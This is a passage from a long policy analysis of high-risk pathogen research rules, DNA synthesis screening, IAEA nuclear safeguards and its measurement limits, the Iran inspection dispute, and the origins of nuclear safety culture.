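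If a project already under way may have become the banned kind of research, the investigator must stop it and report within 24 hours. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its current funding and be ineligible for federal life sciences money for up to five years. One researcher's violation may count against the whole institution.

### What an audit of 25% can catch

The weak point in this process is the researcher who answers "no" and is wrong. Funding agencies are supposed to check the attestations, and the review body may also audit up to 25% of the negative ones each year, chosen at random. If it audits the full quarter, a researcher who files n wrong attestations has a chance of at least one audit equal to

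1 − 0.75ⁿ

which is 25% for one attestation, 58% for three and 76% for five. Combined with a possible five-year ban, that would deter most people from lying. It does less about honest mistakes, since a researcher who sincerely believes the work is harmless isn't thinking about the penalty.

But 25% is a ceiling, and the policy sets no minimum. Suppose agencies receive 20,000 negative attestations a year. Auditing 25% of them would mean checking 5,000 files, or about 20 every working day, and the same body also has to review the difficult cases within 90 days. The real share will probably be far lower. At 2%, the chance of auditing at least one of five wrong attestations would be only about 10%.

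### Which deadlines have agencies met?

| Time allowed | Due date | Who must do what | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 18 October 2026 | Funding agencies set up the single review body | Date passed, no public sign of the body |
| 120 days | 17 November 2026 | Funding agencies issue guidance to institutions | Date passed, no public sign of NIH's guidance |
| 180 days | 16 January 2027 | Institutions set up review entities, name a contact and start training; agencies add the new terms to grants | Not yet due |

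The dates count from 20 July. The government published the policy on 28 July, and counting from then would make each date eight days later, which makes no difference to the table. The agencies may have done more than they have announced, although the review body has to name its members. The policy gives agencies 120 days for their guidance in one passage and 180 in another.

If the later date applies, institutions could receive their instructions on the same day they must finish carrying them out. Delay harms researchers far more than it harms the agencies. According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), suspended projects stay suspended until both the guidance and the review mechanism exist.

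### Forty suspended projects

Those projects show how the definition works in practice. According to a report in the journal *Science*, carried in Chinese translation by 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) ("why new US rules on high-risk pathogen research are controversial"), 40 were suspended in 2025. About half were on tuberculosis. Tuberculosis kills many people, but specialists do not usually expect it to cause a sudden pandemic, because it spreads slowly and antibiotics can treat it. It probably accounts for so many of the suspensions because so much tuberculosis research is about drug resistance, which is one of the seven outcomes. Some other suspended projects studied the antibodies that people make against deadly viruses, without using a pathogen directly.

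Critics of the policy expect more of this. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins University, thinks the policy is meant to discourage all research on infectious disease. She also says that researchers often cannot predict what an experiment will produce, which is why they do it. The American Society for Microbiology said the country should invest in safe facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful work, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

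Lipsitch's similar complaint is more telling because he supports regulation. He had praised the 2024 policy for being specific, but SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* quotes him as saying that the ways officials could implement its successor "range from too permissive to too restrictive". He and Gronvall disagree about how much control the field needs, but both fear that uncertainty will put people off research that carries almost no risk of disease.

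The penalties make institutions more likely to avoid borderline projects. A university that approves one might lose all its federal life sciences money, while a university that drops one loses a single grant. Lawfare's *Let the Experts Shape U.S. Biotech Regulations* predicted the same reaction to an earlier set of proposals, arguing that institutions avoid too wide a range of work when rules are vague about which pathogens and experiments they target.

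### Lists and descriptions

According to its own text, the 2026 policy moves from a list-based to a risk-based approach. Under a list-based rule, such as the 2012 policy, officials name the microbes, and perhaps the experiments, that need review. Under a risk-based rule, officials describe the danger, and people judge whether a particular project fits the description.

The main advantage of a list is that two people who read it will usually agree on what it covers. A list fails when the danger comes from something nobody thought to include. The virus that causes COVID-19, for example, could not have been on any list before 2020. Lists also keep harmless work under review when nobody removes outdated entries.

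A risk-based rule can apply to a new virus on the day someone discovers it. But applying the rule takes judgement, so two committees may reach opposite answers about the same experiment, and a researcher may not find out which is correct until after an audit. The rule also tends to cover more projects, most of them harmless, because very few projects are dangerous.

Suppose, for illustration, that ten of 10,000 projects are dangerous. A list catches six of them and also flags 200 harmless projects, while a broad description catches nine and flags 2,000 harmless ones. The share of flagged projects that are dangerous falls from 6 in 206 (about 3%) with the list to 9 in 2,009 (less than 0.5%) with the description. Catching the three extra dangerous projects means reviewing 1,800 more harmless ones, or 600 for each.

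That might be worthwhile if any of the three could have started a pandemic. It is less so if each review delays a tuberculosis study by months, or if tired reviewers begin to approve projects without checking them carefully. In comments on earlier rules, the ASM warned about this waste of staff and money on projects that pose no threat.

Officials could combine the two types by listing the experiments that always need review and some that never do, then using a general description for the rest. The 2024 policy partly did this, with listed agents for one category of research and a description for the other. Agencies could do something similar by including worked examples in the guidance they must issue under the 2026 policy. Stating whether ordinary resistance testing in tuberculosis counts, for instance, might settle a large share of the suspended cases at once.

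### One chance in a thousand, or one in 33 billion

Even with clearer definitions, reviewers would still have to weigh risks against benefits, which requires estimating how likely a pandemic is. The best-known attempt to do this for altered influenza viruses ended in disagreement, with estimates that differed by a factor of millions.

Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, a biosecurity specialist, published their estimate in 2014 in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*. They multiplied three quantities:

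expected deaths = P(infection) × P(spread, given infection) × deaths in a pandemic

They estimated the chance of a laboratory infection from the American record on select agents, which showed four infections in about 2,000 laboratory-years at BSL-3, or 0.2% per laboratory per year. For the chance that one infected worker would start a pandemic, they used a range of 5% to 60% from models of how an outbreak might grow. Multiplying the two gives a 0.01% to about 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic for each year that a laboratory does the work.

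Past influenza pandemics infected roughly 24% to 38% of the world's population, but nobody knows what share of the people it infected an altered bird flu would kill. Lipsitch and Inglesby therefore estimate that a pandemic would kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people. If each laboratory-year carries a 0.1% chance of causing a pandemic, the expected toll is 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year.

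A second source, the accident record of NIH's infectious disease institute, gave a rate of about one infection per 100 full-time workers a year. That is nearly 70 times the select agent rate of 1.5 per 10,000 approved workers, probably in large part because the institute's figure is based on hours actually worked.

Fouchier replied in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015) that average figures for American laboratories were a poor guide to the risk at his own. None of the infections in the select agent record was influenza. His laboratory in Rotterdam had more barriers than an ordinary BSL-3 laboratory, and it vaccinated its staff against H5N1, kept antiviral drugs ready and had plans to isolate anyone exposed. He lowered his estimate of the risk for each of these precautions and concluded that his work would start a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years, which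 is more than twice the age of the universe.

Fouchier's figure works out to about 3 in 100 billion per year. Lipsitch and Inglesby's is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 per year, roughly 3 million to 30 million times higher.

This gap comes from two choices: whether to start with laboratories in general or with a single very careful one, and how to combine the effects of several safeguards. Six precautions that each cut the risk tenfold reduce it by a factor of a million when multiplied together, provided that they fail independently. Chance in the accident data cannot explain a gap this large, because four infections in 2,000 laboratory-years are compatible with a true rate of about 0.05% to 0.5% a year, only a tenfold range. Differences in the estimated number of deaths are not the main cause either, because the gap is present before the death toll enters the calculation.

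Fouchier was right about the first choice. A laboratory with vaccinated staff and extra barriers should be safer than average, and a regulator who treats all laboratories alike gives none of them a reason to improve. But a rule has to cover every laboratory that might take up the work, including those without these precautions.

His argument is much weaker on the second choice. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a shared fault defeats all the precautions together. For example, staff might believe that a sample is harmless, as CDC's did in 2014, and so use none of them. The risk then cannot fall below a thousandth of its starting level, however many precautions the laboratory adds. Even starting from Lipsitch and Inglesby's lower figure of 1 in 10,000, that leaves a risk of 1 in 10 million a year, over 3,000 times Fouchier's estimate. Ord and colleagues argued that when a calculated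 probability is this small, the chance of a mistake in the calculation is far larger than the probability itself.

Experience will not soon settle how often laboratory infections occur. Even 1,000 laboratory-years without an infection would show only that the annual rate per laboratory is probably below 0.3%, by the 3/n rule for trials with no events. That limit is higher than the rate Lipsitch and Inglesby started with.

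The estimates can still inform a decision. At Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest values, a 0.01% chance of 2 million deaths, one laboratory-year causes an expected 200 deaths. Someone who accepts those values should refuse the work unless it would save at least that many lives, while someone who prefers Fouchier's figure could approve it for almost any benefit. During the funding pause, NIH commissioned a large study of risks and benefits from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. The study mostly compared altered viruses with natural ones and did not give absolute risks, because the data on human error were so poor. The 2026 policy requires an assessment for each doubtful project but does not specify which kind of estimate to use.

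### Work that no federal reviewer sees

Almost all of these rules depend on federal money. Under the 2026 policy, a university that receives federal money must also look for dangerous gain-of-function research in its privately funded laboratories and report it once a year. The funding ban does not apply to that work. For a company without federal grants, the policy is only a strong recommendation, though ignoring it may hurt a later application for federal money. According to a footnote in the policy, stopping all such research would require new legislation.

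The ban also exempts purely computational work, unless it involves a foreign country or institution on a list of concern. A researcher may design a new biological agent on a computer, and the policy applies only when someone proposes to make it. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the White House science office will convene a group to follow developments where biology meets AI. Exempting computational work is defensible because a design can't infect anyone, but someone else can copy a dangerous design and build it in a laboratory that the policy does not cover.

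That person would probably need to buy DNA, which companies make to order. In 2002 scientists used synthetic DNA to build a working poliovirus. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) treats this as the start of efforts to screen orders. In the mid-2000s some firms began voluntarily checking whether customers were ordering pieces of dangerous pathogens.

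On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a new screening policy, 15 months after the deadline in the 2025 executive order. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by two biosecurity specialists at the non-profit, describes its terms. Recipients of federal life sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from approved suppliers, who must verify their customers and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA). A federal standards agency will test the screening software, whereas the 2024 rules let suppliers vouch for themselves. Machines that print DNA inside a laboratory will have to block any job that an approved screener has not cleared. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

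Suppliers that sell only to private buyers still have no duty to screen, and not screening saves them money, which puts firms that do screen at a disadvantage. Large American manufacturers have asked for a law covering the entire market, and the heads of several AI companies joined them in an open letter in June 2026, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

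AEI's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* describes a bill from Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, that would make screening compulsory for everyone who sells to American customers. NTI wants legislators to combine two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, and pass the combined bill early in 2027. The present Congress ends in January, so sponsors would have to reintroduce the legislation. Senator Rand Paul has repeatedly proposed a separate law that would create an independent board to review risky research. Any of these laws would last longer than an executive policy, which the next president could withdraw, as this one withdrew the 2024 rules.

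American law cannot control what laboratories in other countries do. *Strengthen oversight of risky research on pathogens* (Pannu, Palmer and colleagues, 2022) notes that many countries still have little awareness of these risks and few institutions to govern them. The United States now refuses to fund life sciences research in China and other countries of concern, and will fund work elsewhere only if it judges local oversight adequate.

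If some of the refused experiments move abroad, a ban could even increase the danger. Let m be the share of banned projects that continue in another country, and k the accident rate there relative to the American one. The ban lowers the total risk only if

m × k < 1

so if foreign laboratories have three times as many accidents, fewer than a third of the projects may move. Nobody knows either number. Influenza researchers need expensive facilities and steady grants, which suggests that few projects would move quickly. But in 2011 NIH was paying for the experiments in Rotterdam and could have attached conditions to the money. If another government pays for the next ones, American officials will have no grant to withhold.

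## How do nuclear inspectors check that material has not been diverted?

American rules on risky virus research have little hold on laboratories that other governments pay for. Nuclear safeguards are the longest-running attempt to check what other governments do with a dangerous technology. Inspectors from the IAEA, which is based in Vienna, can do this because a nuclear weapon needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make and fairly easy to measure. (Natural uranium contains only 0.7% uranium-235, the form that splits easily. Enrichment raises that share.)

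The first effort to keep the atomic bomb out of the wrong hands focused on controlling knowledge rather than material, and it began before anyone knew whether such a bomb was possible.

### Szilard's attempt at secrecy

In 1933 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany for Britain, thought of the nuclear chain reaction. If splitting one atom released neutrons, those neutrons might split more atoms and so release enormous energy. Szilard patented the idea and assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret, although he knew of no element that would work.

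Chemists in Berlin split uranium in December 1938. Szilard, who was in New York, wanted Nazi Germany to be the last to learn whether the split released extra neutrons. In February 1939 he wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose Paris team was likely to find out, and suggested that physicists might hold back their results. He also pressed Enrico Fermi, who was working on the same question at Columbia University, to keep his results private. Fermi thought a chain reaction was a remote possibility, perhaps 10%. Their colleague Isidor Rabi replied that 10% was not remote if they might die of it.

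Fermi reluctantly agreed to delay a paper. Joliot-Curie's team had already reported in March that splitting atoms released neutrons, and in April he declined to stop publishing. He called the proposal to delay publication reasonable but too late, because a news service had told the American press about similar work. On 22 April his team published an estimate of 3.5 neutrons per split atom (the true figure is about 2.5). Within days, German physicists had written to their government about the possible uses of uranium, including explosives.

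Szilard's plan needed every capable laboratory to agree. If five groups can do an experiment and each has an 80% chance of agreeing to keep quiet, the chance that all five agree is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The biologists who paused recombinant DNA work in 1974 had an easier task because they were postponing experiments rather than hiding discoveries that a rival might publish first.

Secrecy worked better from 1940, when the war had changed physicists' minds and a committee in the United States began asking authors to withhold sensitive papers. Fermi and Szilard did not publish their finding that very pure graphite could help sustain a chain reaction. In Germany, Walther Bothe judged graphite unsuitable after testing some that was not pure enough, and the German project relied on scarce heavy water instead. Historians disagree about how much this slowed the project. But in 1942 the Soviet physicist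 Georgy Flyorov noticed that the leading American researchers had stopped publishing on fission, and he wrote to Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb in secret.

### From a world authority to an inspectorate

After Hiroshima, the US government considered putting nuclear technology under international ownership. A report it published in March 1946 argued that inspectors could not police national nuclear industries, because a country could switch its plants from making fuel to making bombs. The report therefore recommended that an international authority own the uranium mines and run the dangerous plants.

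Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a version of this plan to the United Nations that June. He added that no country should be able to veto the punishment of violators, and that the United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Each side asked the other to take the larger risk, and the plan had effectively failed by the end of the year. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

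President Eisenhower proposed a more modest approach in his "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953. Countries would get help with civilian nuclear technology, and a new agency would make sure they did not use that help for weapons. The statute of that agency, the IAEA, dates from October 1956 and entered into force on 29 July 1957 (IAEA, 2022). It gives the agency two jobs, spreading nuclear technology and checking that nobody misuses it. Critics have long seen a conflict between these jobs, though few countries would have accepted inspectors without getting the technology in return.

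The International Atomic Energy Agency carried out its first field inspection in 1962. Early safeguards usually covered only particular reactors or supplies of fuel, so a country could accept inspectors at an imported reactor and build another next door that they had no right to inspect.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in July 1968 and took effect in March 1970, closed that gap for most of the world. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states, which had all exploded a bomb before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Every other member promises not to acquire a bomb and accepts safeguards on all nuclear material in its peaceful activities. In return, members have a right to civilian nuclear technology, and all members, including these five, promise to negotiate towards disarmament. India, Israel and Pakistan never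 joined.

Each non-nuclear-weapon state signs a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA to carry out its promise. The earliest agreements date from 1972, almost 27 years after the first nuclear explosion.

### Declarations, measurements and seals

Safeguards start with a declaration in which the state tells the IAEA what nuclear material it has, where it is and how each plant is laid out. Operators keep accounts of all nuclear material that enters and leaves their plants, and the state sends the IAEA regular reports.

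Inspectors then visit to compare the accounts with the material. At an ordinary power reactor they mostly count the fuel assemblies, because these are large and numbered. At other sites they weigh containers, measure radiation with portable detectors and send a few samples to a laboratory.

Inspectors cannot measure everything, so they measure a random sample of items. If a store holds 200 cans, each with 2 kg of plutonium, someone who wants 8 kg has to empty four. To have a 90% chance of picking at least one empty can, inspectors must measure 87 of the 200. A thief might instead take a little from each of many cans. The sample is then more likely to include a tampered can, but inspectors need a more precise measurement to notice the loss.

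Repeating all this at every visit would take too long. Inspectors therefore close a measured container with a seal that shows whether someone has opened it, and set up cameras to record movements around it. If the seal is intact and the recordings show nothing unusual, they can rely on the earlier measurement. They call this continuity of knowledge. If they lose it, because a camera fails or a state removes the seals, they have to measure the material again.

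The IAEA sets its goals in significant quantities, the approximate amounts of material that could be enough to make a nuclear explosive. How quickly it aims to notice a loss depends roughly on how long a country would need to turn the material into a weapon.

| Material | Significant quantity | Goal for detecting a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 1 month |
| Fresh highly enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 month |
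| Plutonium still inside used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 1 year |

Some critics consider these amounts too large. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium, and the IAEA's 8 kg includes an allowance for losses in manufacture.

*Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014) explains that the one-month goal applies to an abrupt diversion. If a state removes material a little at a time, the goal is to detect the removal within a year of its start. The agency's outside advisers recommended at least a 90–95% chance of detecting the loss of one significant quantity, with false alarms less than 5% of the time.

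### How a plant could lose 33 bombs' worth

Counting does not work at plants that handle nuclear material as liquid, gas or powder. The hardest case is a reprocessing plant, which dissolves used reactor fuel in acid and separates out the plutonium. There, inspectors draw up a balance:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg, ships 7,900 kg and ends with 590 kg, then 10 kg is unaccounted for. This can happen without anyone taking any, because powder sticks to the equipment, some plutonium goes out with the waste, and every measurement is slightly wrong.

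Suppose the plant separates 8,000 kg a year, about what Japan's Rokkasho plant is designed to do, and the balance has a standard error of 1%, or 80 kg. Even if nobody steals anything, the result will often be tens of kilograms above or below zero. To keep false alarms to 5%, the inspectors must set the alarm at 1.645 standard errors, or about 132 kg. But a theft of exactly 132 kg would trigger that alarm only half the time, because errors are as likely to hide part of the loss as to exaggerate it. For a 95% chance of detection, the loss has to be another 1.645 standard errors larger:

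(1.645 + 1.645) × 80 ≈ 264 kg

or 33 significant quantities. Kuperman and colleagues give a similar figure, 246 kg, for a plant that processes 800 tonnes of used fuel a year.

If a state diverted 8 kg, this balance would trigger an alarm about 6% of the time, barely more often than if the state had diverted nothing. Even if the state diverted 80 kg, enough for ten weapons, the chance of detection would be only 26%.

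The IAEA has acknowledged that it cannot reach the 90–95% goal at such plants. According to Kuperman and colleagues, the agency met its target only by relaxing it to a standard based on what its instruments could detect. They also found no sign that the underlying measurements had improved, since the expected error at reprocessing plants was 1% in both 1990 and 2001.

A plant can do much better by drawing up its balance more often, because less plutonium passes through between one balance and the next. If the error stays at 1% of what passes through, the figures are:

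| Balance drawn up | Plutonium handled in between | Standard error | Loss detectable with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every year | 8,000 kg | 80 kg | 264 kg |
| Every month | 667 kg | 6.7 kg | 22 kg |
| Every week | 154 kg | 1.5 kg | 5 kg |

On these figures, a weekly balance would detect the sudden loss of one significant quantity. Marvin Miller, a physicist at MIT, reached the same conclusion in 1990. But emptying and measuring a large plant takes about a week, so operators instead use near-real-time accounting, in which instruments estimate the plutonium in the tanks and pipes while the plant is running. These estimates add errors that the table does not include.

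Frequent testing also produces more false alarms. If each of 52 weekly tests has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a plant has a 93% chance of at least one a year. Inspectors can raise the alarm threshold to bring the yearly chance back to 5%, but this increases the detectable loss to about 7 kg, still just under 8 kg.

Slow theft is much harder to catch. Someone who takes 8 kg over a year removes about 150 grams a week, a tenth of the weekly measurement error. If the errors are random, they partly cancel out when inspectors add up the weekly results, and a loss of about 37 kg over the year becomes detectable. But errors caused by one badly calibrated instrument all go in the same direction and accumulate, so the smallest detectable loss is 264 kg.

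Two Japanese plants at Tokai ran into these problems. At a fuel fabrication plant, about 70 kg of plutonium had built up on the equipment by 1994, and the operator had to stop work and clean the equipment to show that the plutonium was still there. At a nearby reprocessing plant, officials acknowledged in 2003 that the plutonium measured over 25 years was about 206 kg less than expected. They attributed most of the shortfall to waste, radioactive decay and overestimates of how much plutonium had been in the fuel. Nobody has shown that Japan diverted any of it, but the accounts alone could not rule that out. In such cases, inspectors can either accuse a country that may be innocent or say nothing and miss their deadline.

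Some reprocessing plants supplement accounting with seals and cameras. Seals on tanks of dissolved plutonium would reveal an unauthorised withdrawal, and cameras monitor the used fuel as it moves from the storage pool to the machine that chops it up. Kuperman and colleagues accept that these measures help but point out that many areas have too many pipes, valves and pumps to monitor.

Suppose the seals, cameras and inspectors have a 70% chance of catching a theft of 8 kg, independently of the accounts. The combined chance is

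1 − (0.94 × 0.30) ≈ 0.72

or 72%, almost all of it from the seals, cameras and inspectors. The critics are therefore right that accounting cannot detect the loss of one bomb's worth of plutonium from a large plant, but this doesn't mean that a state would probably get away with it. That depends mainly on how well the other measures work, and nobody has a reliable figure for that.

Designers could make inspection easier by planning for it before construction, but companies worry about revealing trade secrets. When inspectors arrived at Brazil's Resende enrichment plant in 2004, they found large parts of it behind walls and coverings. They reached an agreement on access later that year. Fortunately, few countries have such plants, and Kuperman and colleagues counted only about 25 enrichment, reprocessing and plutonium-fuel plants operating worldwide.

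### What Iraq left out of its accounts

Even good accounts cover only the material that a state declares. Iraq had a comprehensive safeguards agreement from 1972. Inspectors regularly checked the fuel of its research reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found it in order.

After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go almost anywhere in the country. In June a team chased a convoy of lorries near Fallujah and photographed the cargo while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. The lorries were carrying parts of calutrons, machines that enrich uranium with huge magnets. Inspectors later uncovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium and design a weapon, some of it in buildings at Tuwaitha that they had never had reason to enter.

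After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also began a crash programme to extract the highly enriched uranium from its declared reactor fuel and make a bomb. Inspectors normally came about twice a year, which left Iraq months to work on the material between inspections. Allied bombing in January 1991 ended the attempt.

In principle the IAEA could already ask for a special inspection at an undeclared site, but it needed some reason to suspect that one existed. The Additional Protocol, whose model text the IAEA's Board approved in 1997, was meant to provide the information it lacked. A state that accepts the protocol must report on its whole nuclear industry, from uranium mines to research and the manufacture of enrichment equipment. Inspectors can visit many more places, often with 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces with cloths that pick up microscopic traces of uranium or plutonium. These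 traces can remain after a building has been thoroughly cleaned and show what was done there.

Countries can decline to sign the protocol. To encourage them to sign, and to save money, the IAEA offers fewer routine checks at declared plants once it is satisfied that a country has no secret ones. Kuperman and colleagues welcome less predictable inspections but think reducing routine checks may be a mistake, because it is safe only if the agency can find every secret plant and the country does not send diverted material abroad for processing.

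### What the IAEA can say about 190 states

In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states. Of these, 182 had comprehensive agreements, and 137 of those also had an Additional Protocol in force. For 75 of the 137, the agency reached what it calls the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. For 61 others, it concluded only that declared material remained in peaceful activities.

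The 45 states with a comprehensive agreement but no protocol could not receive the broader conclusion. Coverage is growing slowly. The IAEA reports that 191 states had safeguards agreements and 144 had protocols by 30 June 2025.

Some countries with very little nuclear material have a simplified arrangement that suspends most inspections. The Board tightened its terms more than 20 years ago, but some states still use the old version. The EU complained to the Board in June 2026 that the agency cannot draw any conclusion about those states. Most of them have no nuclear industry, so the immediate risk is probably small, though the old terms would make it easier for a country to hide something.

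The broader conclusion takes time because failing to find a secret plant is weak evidence that there isn't one. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a country has a hidden plant, and that inspectors would find it in any given year with a probability of 30%. After one year without a discovery, the chance falls to

(0.02 × 0.7) / (0.98 + 0.02 × 0.7) ≈ 0.014

or 1.4%. After five such years it is about 0.3%. Under the system that failed in Iraq, the chance of finding a hidden plant was close to zero, so years of satisfactory inspections barely changed the odds. Even with the protocol, five years is an optimistic case, because a plant hidden well enough to escape notice one year is likely to escape it the next.

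### Iran since June 2025

Iran is now the hardest case for safeguards. Before June 2025 the IAEA calculated that Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog raises ‘proliferation’ fears over Iran sites* (2026). That stock contained about 264 kg of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities, and needed only a little more enrichment to reach weapons grade.

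On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's 35-country Board found Iran in breach of its obligations, and Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the same day. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that day. The United States joined the attack, and the strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be working. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes the agency as saying, 17 months later, that it still did not know the Isfahan plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material.

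Iran has not let inspectors into the bombed sites since the attacks. The IAEA (2025) reported in November 2025 that inspectors had returned to many undamaged sites. After fighting resumed on 28 February 2026, the agency stopped its verification work in Iran, according to a report quoted by the Institute for Science and International Security (2026), an American research group.

In June 2026, US Vice President JD Vance announced that Iran would let inspectors return. The next day, Iran's foreign ministry ruled out visits to the bombed nuclear sites, according to Naharnet's *Iran says UN watchdog will not be allowed to inspect bombed nuclear sites* (2026). Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said the US–Iranian deal required access for inspectors, but Iran said key sites would stay closed until a final agreement (The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors access to Iran*).

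On 9 September the Board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the UN Security Council. Russia, China and Niger voted against. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) says the Council is unlikely to act, because Russia and China can veto any action. It cites a June 2026 finding of non-compliance over Iran's refusals since the strikes, whereas The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC* cites a June 2025 finding over older questions about undeclared sites.

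At the Board's next meeting, on 19 November, Grossi reported that the only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power station. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the four countries argued that no technical obstacle prevented a visit and that inspectors had long been ready. They were most worried about the enriched uranium, which nobody had verified for a year and a half, although the IAEA aims to verify such material every month.

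Iran replies that its attackers caused the problem. Its ambassador, Reza Najafi, told the same meeting that holding Iran responsible would be blaming the victim, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) by the Iranian state broadcaster PressTV. He had told the Board in September that the strikes made safe access "materially impossible".

Iran has also set conditions for inspections. In August its nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, demanded an agreed procedure for inspecting sites in wartime (PressTV, *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established*, 2026). In September President Masoud Pezeshkian said Iran would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement. On 29 November Eslami said the IAEA must first condemn the strikes (Benari, *Iran demands IAEA condemn US and Israeli strikes before inspections*,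 2026).

By 7 December the IAEA had no inspectors in Iran, and Eslami said the country's supreme leader had not authorised talks (PressTV, *IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has not authorized talks*, 2026).

Iran's fear of further attack is reasonable, because a report confirming where the surviving uranium is could be used to choose targets. But that fear explains a demand for security guarantees better than it explains a demand for condemnation, which would not make any site safer. The four Western governments have the stronger legal case, since Iran's safeguards agreement has no exemption for bombed sites. However, one of the four, the United States, helped bomb the sites they want inspected.

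None of this shows that Iran has diverted the uranium, which may still be in tunnels that the bombing sealed. The Institute for Science and International Security names Fordow and two sites near Natanz as other places where it might be buried. The longer inspectors stay away, the harder it will be to find out whether any was diverted. When they return, they will have to locate and measure the whole stock again. If some of it is missing, Iran can say that it is under the rubble.

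### Material, consent and enforcement

Nuclear safeguards depend on the material being scarce and unable to multiply. Inspectors can account for plutonium because every kilogram has to come out of a reactor and a reprocessing plant. They could not do the same for a microbe, because anyone who steals a drop of culture can grow as much as they like. This is a difficulty for any plan to copy the IAEA for pathogens, and also for proposals to copy it for AI, since software is easy to copy.

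Inspectors also depend on the inspected country's consent. South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them before joining the NPT in 1991. It then opened its records and buildings to the IAEA, and inspectors reconstructed years of past uranium production. In Iran, inspectors cannot establish where one known stockpile is. A country can also leave the treaty with three months' notice.

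When a country withdraws its consent, the IAEA can only report the country to the Security Council, where any of the five nuclear-weapon states can veto a response. The IAEA's Board reported Iran once before, in 2006. The Council ordered Iran to halt some of its nuclear work and imposed sanctions when it refused. The sanctions helped bring about a 2015 deal that limited enrichment, but the United States left the deal in 2018.

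Inspectors detected North Korea's false declaration early, but other governments could not stop it from building a nuclear weapon. The country declared in 1992 that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, all on one occasion. Inspectors' samples showed that it had separated plutonium several times and therefore probably had more than it admitted. It refused a special inspection, and the Board reported it to the Security Council in 1993. A 1994 deal with the United States froze its plutonium production for eight years. After the deal collapsed, North Korea expelled the inspectors in December 2002, announced its withdrawal from the treaty in January 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006.

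## Can a safety culture be built before the first disaster?

Safeguards inspectors do not check whether a country's reactor operators are careful. That care depends largely on safety culture, the shared attitudes and habits that determine how much weight an organisation gives to safety in practice. Most organisations that people now treat as models developed their safety culture after an accident. The main exception is the US Navy's reactor programme, which began with strict habits and has never had a reactor accident.

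### A term from Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986, operators at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine were testing whether a turbine that was slowing down could still power the reactor's cooling pumps. They had switched off several safety systems and let the reactor's power fall so low that it became unstable. When they pressed the shutdown button, a design flaw caused the control rods to briefly speed up the reaction, and the reactor exploded. About 30 workers and firefighters died within a few months.

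The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, a panel of experts that advises the head of the IAEA, introduced the term "safety culture" in its 1986 report on the Chernobyl accident. The panel relied on the Soviet account, which mostly blamed the operators. In 1992 it revised its view because Soviet designers had known about a flaw in the reactor and had not properly warned the operators. It concluded that safety culture had also been poor among the designers and regulators.

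The panel's *Safety Culture* (IAEA, 1991) defines safety culture as the set of characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, which ensures that nuclear safety issues receive, as an overriding priority, "the attention warranted by their significance". The definition does not specify how much attention a given issue warrants, which is usually what people disagree about before an accident. The panel also expected every organisation to reply, "But this is what we do already".

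### Two deaths at Los Alamos

At the end of the Second World War, physicists at Los Alamos in New Mexico tested by hand how close a plutonium sphere was to a runaway chain reaction. They surrounded the sphere with material that reflected neutrons back into it. If they added slightly too much of it, the reaction would grow faster than anyone could respond.

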